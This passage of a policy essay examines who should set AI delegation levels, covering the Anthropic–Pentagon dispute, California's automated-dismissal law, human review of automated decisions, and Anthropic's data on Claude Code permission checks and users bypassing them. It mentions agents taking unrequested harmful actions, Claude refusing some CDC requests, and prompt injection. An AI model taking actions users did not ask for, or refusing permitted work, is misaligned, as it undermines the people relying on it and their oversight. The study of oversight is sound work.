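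On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

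The two sides were closer on the level of delegation than on who should set it. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". "Involvement" could mean approving each strike or only choosing the area where a weapon searches for targets. But the department was mainly refusing to let a supplier write the limit into a contract.

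Anthropic based its case largely on its knowledge of AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company had proposed the limits because it understood how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing military operations. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

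The Pentagon based its argument on accountability. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, and accused Anthropic's "unelected tech executives" of seeking a veto over operations. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that the Justice Department also argued that the restrictions created uncertainty about how the military could use Claude and might disable systems during operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

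Anthropic's argument is persuasive about reliability, which a developer can test. It is weaker about surveillance, because the main question there is how much privacy Americans should give up for security, which a software company has no special authority to decide. The Pentagon is right that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Yet "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has not legislated, and it leaves the department to interpret many of the limits on itself. The department could also have bought from another company, as Hegseth pointed out when he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. It would lose that option if every leading developer insisted on the same terms, and private companies would then be setting the limits for the state.

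The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, alter it or shut it down. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., stressed Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These can both be true, because a developer may have no access to a deployed copy and still decide, in training, what the next model will refuse to do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

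The Pentagon's fear resembles the council's uncertainty about *b*. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. That left its distrust of Anthropic, and the California judge, Rita Lin, found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own product. The appeals court's majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, and held that the company's good intentions made no difference.

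The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a prior hearing and misused the procurement statute behind one designation. On 25 September, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Associated Press, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

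On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Anthropic's request was still pending, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the full court to grant it.

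Neither ruling settles who should limit autonomous weapons. The judges decided whether the government could exclude or punish a supplier that insisted on limits, and Lin wrote that the department remains free to choose its vendor. Congress could settle the matter by statute. The people with the most to lose, such as civilians near an autonomous weapon, had no part in the contract talks. The closest they came to being represented was through briefs from outside groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which appears in the docket published with Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

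### California's law on dismissals

California's legislature did settle a narrower question with its No Robo Bosses Act, which limits how employers may use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers and became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on such a system. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result using the information behind it or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* adds that the employer may not use a result that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading, and must tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system.

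National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot dismiss her based on the software's finding. Legislators could write this rule without knowing how the software works, because they only had to judge that losing a job is serious enough to require a person's attention. The legislature limited how much employers can automate, but employers may still choose to automate less.

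The act also shows how slowly a legislature can move. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he called it overly broad and thought, for instance, that its restriction on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding their best workers. The new act applies from July 2027, about 21 months after the veto. Until then, the act leaves employers free to set the level themselves.

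The delay produced a narrower law, which may be better drafted but protects fewer people. According to National Law Review, the earlier bill would have covered hiring and promotion, protected independent contractors as well as employees, and required notice before an employer used a system. Employees had organised support, and the head of the state's federation of labour unions credited the result to "letting workers lead", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026). Job applicants have no union at the company that rejects them, and most housing claimants also lack organised representation, so a legislature that listens mainly to organised groups could easily overlook them.

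### Knowledge, exposure and accountability

Experts tend to assign responsibility for AI risks to the parties least exposed to them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds about 24 risks, including people's loss of agency and autonomy. The experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. Across the risks, they judged AI users and the public most vulnerable and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

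That overall pattern is only a rough guide to who should protect people's power to decide, because it covers dangers as different as cyberattacks and false information. Saeri and colleagues also define responsibility partly by who is able to address a risk. Developers may rate highly because they control the software, but that ability does not entitle them to choose for everyone else. The next table compares the candidates in the benefits office.

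| Who sets the level | Knowledge | Exposure to harm | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Her own circumstances, rarely the system | May lose her home | Answers to nobody for the effect on others |
| Official | The individual file | Complaints and extra work | Answers to managers |
| Office | Backlog, budget and overall results | Pays for the errors that come to light | Answers to courts, the council and voters |
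| Developer | The system's limits, less about local claims | May lose contracts and reputation | Answers mainly to its customers |
| Legislature | Broad effects, little about any one system | Little, apart from lost votes | Answers to voters at elections |

Because their weaknesses differ, the candidates can share the choice. The legislature could forbid some delegations, and the developer could be required to disclose where its system fails. The managers could then choose among the remaining levels, while officials could still take back unusual files, including at a claimant's request. Such a scheme needs a rule for settling conflicts between the parties. Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a plausible claim to set the same limit, and no statute specified whose claim should prevail.

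A town can also change who is exposed to harm. Suppose the council made the office pay 3,000 to everyone it wrongly refused. The extra 1,200 wrongful refusals would then cost the office 3.6 million, more than the 1.96 million that the machine saves, so the managers would have good reason to keep their officials. But if only the one in ten who appealed received the money, the office would pay 360,000 and still save 1.6 million by automating. The council could instead estimate the total number of wrongful refusals from a random sample and charge the office for all of them.

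## Whether a human reviewer really keeps the decision

Having a person review the machine's decision would satisfy some of the arguments for keeping decisions with people. But if reviewers approve whatever the machine shows them, the town keeps only formal power over the decision.

Huq had the opposite worry, that reviewers also overturn correct decisions. It therefore matters how often reviewers intervene and how often they are right when they do.

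### When review reduces errors

Suppose that the machine in the benefits office errs in 7% of claims and an official reviews every decision. Let *c* be the share of the machine's errors that she catches and corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of claims still wrong is:

*0.07(1 − c) + 0.93w*

The first term covers the errors she misses and the second covers the errors she adds. Review helps only if the total is below 0.07, so 0.93*w* must be less than 0.07*c*. If she catches 40% of the errors, *w* must stay below about 3%. Out of 40,000 claims, the machine gets 2,800 wrong and she corrects 1,120 of them. But the machine also gets 37,200 right, and if she overturns 3% of those, she adds 1,116 errors, nearly as many as she corrected.

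For a machine with error rate *e*, review helps if *w* is less than *c* × *e*/(1 − *e*). This limit falls as the machine improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. The next table shows how the effect of review changes with the machine's error rate for an official who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions.

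| Machine's error rate | Error rate after her review | *w* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 7% | 6.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The reviewer is a valuable check on the worst machine, but she more than doubles the errors of the best one. She would be useful with the best machine only if she overruled it very rarely, and to an outsider that would look much like rubber-stamping.

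For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of a reviewer's overrides must be right. The threshold changes if some errors are worse than others. With the earlier weights of 3,000 for a wrongful refusal and 1,000 for a wrongful payment, an official who reviews only refusals does more good than harm if more than a quarter of her overrides are right, leaving aside the cost of her time.

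Hardship claims don't fit the formula, because officials disagree about which decisions are errors. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, it is also hard to prove that the machine swayed a reviewer if nobody can say what an unbiased one would have decided.

### What policies expect of reviewers

Many governments have assumed that officials can oversee algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk-assessment tools used in American courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents through searches and earlier literature, so the counts are only a rough guide to what governments require.

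Green argues that all three approaches fail. An office can get round a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Officials in courts and child welfare mostly have discretion already, and on his reading of the evidence they tend to use it badly. None of the seven documents that ask for meaningful input defines it precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. He thinks each of these either does little to improve decisions or is extremely hard to achieve.

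His examples include both kinds of failure. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate, so their *c* in the formula was low. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised the number of people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

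Green's second objection is that requiring human review can make matters worse by reassuring everyone. Managers might buy an AI system they would otherwise have rejected because they expect officials to catch its mistakes. If a claimant then loses her flat, the managers can blame the official who signed the letter. This objection is serious even where review does some good, because the official may have had no say in the purchase and only five minutes to review the file.

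The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests, and he mentions an exception himself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a tool that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of its errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of decisions made with erroneous scores, distinguishes automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, from algorithm aversion, or following a machine too little. Which one dominates depends on the type of task and the level of automation, so a result from one office may not hold in another.

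### Deference, aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead someone to follow a machine's bad advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. A benefits official makes the first mistake if she refuses a claim on the machine's advice even though the tenant's insurance letter, which she has in front of her, contradicts it. She makes the second if she pays a claim supported by a forged lease because the machine did not flag it.

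An AI's wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

But people do not defer to machines in every setting. In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no automation bias, since participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. This does not mean that participants checked the algorithm's advice well, because a reviewer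 can trust a machine and a person equally and still trust both too much.

Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a machine or an expert. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, found neither bias. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, so the result may not apply to officials at other times.

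An office that measured only averages could miss selective adherence. Suppose the machine errs on 7% of files in each of two equally large groups of claimants, and officials catch 60% of the errors in one group and 20% in the other. The average is the 40% used earlier, but 2.8% of the first group and 5.6% of the second are left with an uncorrected error. Reviewing every file would not close that gap, because it comes from officials correcting errors less often for the second group.

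The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on whether human overseers prevent discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and were paid according to how well an applicant they had picked performed.

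Some of the professionals chose alone, and others saw grades from an AI. A fair version of the AI ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate, but participants were just as likely to follow it as the fair version.

The professionals didn't follow either the generic AI or the fair AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Yet the AI's discrimination still affected their choices. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair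 AI removed the gender bias but left a bias over nationality.

This combination is worse than either failure alone, because the professionals gave up most of the benefit of good advice and still absorbed the bias in bad advice. The task was artificial, since nobody lost a real job, and a week of training might have changed the results. But a machine can evidently influence a reviewer who often overrides it, so an office that cites its officials' many overrides as proof of independence could be mistaken.

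In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. A benefits official is in much the same position if her manager wants the backlog cleared and wrongly refused claimants seldom appeal.

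### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because it pools many experiments, it depends less on the peculiarities of any one. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

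On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

When people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. When the same experimental design was used for classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

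The formula shows how differently the two groups of reviewers performed. With the birds, errors fell from the AI's 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from the AI's 27% to 31%, so people must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored exactly as well as the AI, so any results worse than the AI's came from people who intervened. These people did keep the decision, but they made it worse. Rubber-stamping therefore can't fully explain why human review disappoints.

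*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis of generative AI, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. Only 171 of these measurements bear on the second comparison, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed errors. The similarity of the results is still informative, because the two sets of studies were almost entirely different and the later one covered newer systems.

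The two comparisons suit different views. Someone who believes that a person must decide in any case will compare an official who has a machine with one who has none, and the machine helps her. On the performance view, the office should compare the official and machine together with the better of the two working alone, and it would often do better to use only one of them. Both sides can cite the same experiments accurately. But the experiments measured speed, accuracy or quality, so they could not show whether a defendant is owed a human judge.

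One promising alternative to having a person check the machine's whole decision is to give people and AI different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found better results when the work was divided this way. The association could have other causes, though, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, with inconclusive results. In the benefits office, the machine would calculate income and the official would make her own decision about hardship instead of reviewing the machine's.

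### Polish job centres

Staff in Polish job centres had supervisors and queues, which laboratory participants do not. From 2014, the centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview on a computer. It placed around 30% of people in the third profile, which was for those with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice local centres offered them little.

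The government had meant the system to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse each result. Early statistics indicate that they refused just under 1 in 100. The main reason was that they lacked the time to consider the decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a refusal.

Staff rarely overrode the tool even though it was flawed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), a statistical re-analysis, concluded that the tool's data and the choice and use of its statistical model fell short of basic standards. Nobody published a reliable error rate. If it was 7%, as low as in the benefits office, staff who overrode 1% of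 results could have caught at most one error in seven.

The override rate may understate the clerks' influence. During the interview, they had to match each person's account of the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 options. A clerk who wanted a different profile could choose a different option without an override appearing in the statistics. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* likewise argues that a tool meant to standardise selection still required a great deal from the staff who used it. In many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person.

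Some Polish clerks therefore kept more of the decision than the 1% suggests, but informally and unevenly. Unemployed people could not find out how the system had scored them or demand that a human intervene, so their prospects depended on which clerk they met. People outside the job centres ended the system. Campaigners obtained the scoring rules, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish it, and its use ended in 2019, according to GISWatch.

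### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that directly measured how many serious errors people catch when they approve a machine's actions one at a time. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming, and in one mode it asks the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

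The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic ran the study to support a product change that made the automated check the default for many customers, so it stood to benefit if human review did poorly. The testers were also not working on their own projects. A programmer who could lose a month of her own work would probably read more carefully than someone paid to complete a session in a test environment. The study is therefore weak evidence about the exact catch rate in real use. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had the same amount at stake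 throughout.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This partly answers the objection about the testers. But an AI model did the grading, and users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

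Claude Code users approve 97% of its individual requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is more informative when compared with how users respond to plans for a whole piece of work, 39% of which they reject.

Users may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans. But it does show that the same people who approve individual commands with little scrutiny will readily reject a plan. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what users want, which users can judge better than the AI can, though the AI may be better at predicting whether a particular line of code might delete a database.

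Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that looks up 12 records for each claim. An official who must approve every lookup will click 12 times per file and may soon stop reading. She could instead approve how the agent handles a type of claim, then answer one question on each difficult file, such as whether a refusal would cause the family hardship.

### Time, information, authority and few cases

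If an official needs 20 minutes to check a claim properly, reviewing all 40,000 takes about 13,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. At five minutes each, two people could do it, but they would mostly be reading the machine's summary. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research finding that time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on decision aids. An office that installs a machine to save on staff will be tempted to allow only five minutes, and would then lose the human check that made the machine acceptable.

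Reviewing fewer cases is the obvious way to give each one 20 minutes. Suppose the office can pick out 4,000 doubtful claims, of which the machine gets 20% wrong. An official who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions would fix 320 errors and introduce 64 new ones, a net reduction of 256. Reviewing all 40,000 claims at the same rates would have removed a net 376, so she achieves about two thirds of the improvement by reviewing a tenth of the claims. If the lighter load lets her catch 60% of errors instead of 40%, she removes a net 416, more than the 376 from reviewing every claim.

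Human review depends on finding the doubtful claims. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert an official when, for example, income records conflict or a claimant reports undocumented hardship. It also warns against assuming that the system will detect cases it can't handle, because it may give a wrong answer with high confidence in a situation its makers never foresaw. The welfare office should therefore also send officials a random sample of claims, and let claimants and officials request a review.

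As with statistical rules, an official can improve on the machine's decision only if she has information it lacks, perhaps from a telephone call to the claimant. It is doubtful that an explanation of the machine's output can replace that information. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

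Reviewers need more than formal permission to override a system. The Polish clerks had that permission, but using it could get them into trouble and approving apparently could not, so a sensible employee would approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm the careers of reviewers who work under speed targets, and that reviewers train on cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. Officials should still have to answer for their decisions, since this has reduced automation bias in some research. It would be fairer to question wrong approvals as seriously as wrong overrides.

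Even then, an office should measure whether its review works. It could borrow Anthropic's method and add 200 files with known errors to a year's work, making sure that no letters go out on them. If the official catches 80, her estimated catch rate is 40%, give or take seven percentage points. Comparing catch rates between groups of claimants would expose selective adherence. A second official could re-examine a sample of her overrides to see whether most were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

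Green would require this kind of evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the system in writing, show that people can oversee it as planned, and win public approval. That puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is reasonable, since a claimant cannot test its reviewers herself. The EDPS suggests that agencies already using such systems should presume the machine is making the decisions if officials rely heavily on its recommendations, even when an official signs the letters.

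## What people delegate when the choice is theirs

An official who reviews a machine's decisions usually works at a level of delegation that her managers chose, but a programmer who runs an AI agent on her own laptop can choose the level herself and change it at any time. Letting her choose seems the simplest way to respect her autonomy, but she may have kept the default settings or clicked whatever got the work moving without considering the choice. The choice also may not be hers alone to make if the agent's mistakes harm other people.

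### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of measurements, based on millions of interactions between people and AI agents. Much of it concerns the programming agent Claude Code, whose users can approve each action or switch on full auto-approval, and can interrupt the agent while it works.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

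Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next action when the agent asks. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Another reading is that users stop checking once the agent has worked well for a while, but then experienced users should have interrupted less.

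That argument has some force, but interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. The 9% is an average over all experienced users, so people who still approve actions by hand may account for much of it. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. These users were evidently watching, but someone who notices that an agent is slow may still miss a dangerous command.

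Part of the rise in auto-approval may also come from heavy users who trusted the agent more from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day.

Anthropic's internal results fit better with the idea that people choose deliberately how much to delegate. Between August and December, the average number of staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less often is reasonable when the agent does better. But these staff work for the company that makes the agent, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

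The agent also affects how much people delegate. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). A user who has switched on auto-approval therefore still makes some decisions, though the agent chooses which ones.

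Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A complex task can take hundreds of steps, which makes approving each one impractical. Both percentages are upper limits, because some actions were wrongly classified as involving a human.

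Most of this delegation seems to put little at risk. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and the recipient of a wrong email had no say in whether anyone checked it. Some of the actions may have been tests, which Anthropic could not always distinguish from real use.

All these figures come from one company's products, and an AI model made most of the classifications. Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, which suits loose supervision because a programmer can run the program and see whether it works. A benefits official has no such test for a hardship decision. Anthropic accepts that people may loosen their supervision more slowly in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The company, which sells the products that such a rule would slow down, advises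 governments not to require a person to approve every action. That advice is therefore better supported for programming than for benefits.

### The power of the default

Users decide how much to delegate starting from a default set by the developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an original default in which the agent asked for approval before changing any file or running any command. Part of the rise in auto-approval may simply be users moving away from that cautious setting once they knew how.

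By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

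Some of these users may not have understood what they were permitting. Only 5% had a rule allowing every command, but another 43% had allowed any command that runs through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, even though the second kind sounds like permission to use one tool. Professional programmers may well have known this and accepted the risk. Any users who didn't know had delegated far more than they intended, as the first objection describes.

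On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve them. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In October Anthropic announced that the same default would reach most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan could opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default for them.

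The new default increased delegation for some people and reduced it for others. A user who had been approving every action now leaves most of them to the machine. A user who had allowed all Python commands now has slightly less freedom, because the automated mode ignores such broad rules while it is on. The check is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secret data outside the organisation. A user who wants one of those has to leave the mode or run the command herself.

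Individuals can switch modes with a keystroke, and a default that someone has pinned stays in place. An employer can also set the default for all its staff or turn the automated mode off entirely, so users have the choice only where their employer has not already made it.

A developer has to set some default, and there is a good case for choosing the one that protects most people best. In the company's experiment with paid testers, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the new mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads.

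The change also makes it harder to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Under the old default, new users left full auto-approval off in about 80% of their sessions. If most new users keep whatever setting they are given, most will now let the agent run, even if their opinions match those of users who joined a year earlier. Low delegation before August and high delegation afterwards could both result from people keeping the default.

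### Where programmers say they would stop

A survey can ask people what they want without giving them a default setting. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models sorted the developers' written answers, which covered 1,535 developer-task pairs, into five levels of delegation. Two researchers coded a sample by hand and agreed closely with the models.

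At the first of the five levels, AI has no role, and at the second it only makes suggestions. At the third it produces the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves. At the fourth it goes ahead unless the developer vetoes the result, and at the fifth it acts with minimal human involvement. The median reply was the third level. Developers chose the third level or lower in 74% of replies, the fourth in 10%, and the fifth in 16%.

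How much developers wanted to delegate depended heavily on the kind of work. The median developer wanted only suggestions from AI for design and planning, and for a group of tasks that included mentoring and communication. Several did not want AI involved in mentoring at all. Developers were most willing to delegate testing and security checks, though many still wanted to approve the results.

Choudhuri and colleagues also examined the reasons for these limits. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI decide without their approval, and those who found a task demanding were more willing. These effects were modest. For a developer with a 26% chance of letting AI decide, a one-standard-deviation increase in identification with the task would lower the chance to about 22%, and the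 same increase in demands would raise it to about 30%.

People can defend keeping a task because they will have to answer for it, or because it is the part of their job they care about. A heavy workload is a more doubtful reason for delegating one. One developer who loved programming still favoured full automation, writing that "there is simply too much work to do". That may be sensible in the circumstances, but her employer controls the workload and so has partly set the level of delegation for her.

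People differed greatly in how much delegation they accepted. The factors in the main statistical model, including the kind of work, explained about 7% of the variation, and adding stable differences between individuals raised this to about 49%. This supports letting people choose, since any single level would give many of them more or less delegation than they wanted. However, the study covered only one company, which encourages its staff to use AI, and the researchers had to leave out 412 participants whose written answers lacked substance.

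### Travel, money and mental health

Programmers might be unusual in wanting to keep approval. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States about 45 tasks in nine areas of life and work. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do the whole task, from none (scored 0) to all (scored 4).

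People were keenest to delegate travel tasks (average score 2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by personal finance (2.07) and physical health (1.95). Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51, and 32% of replies in that area wanted no AI involvement. Across all areas, only 15% of replies wanted AI to do everything and 16% wanted it to do nothing. Most wanted something in between, as the developers at Microsoft did.

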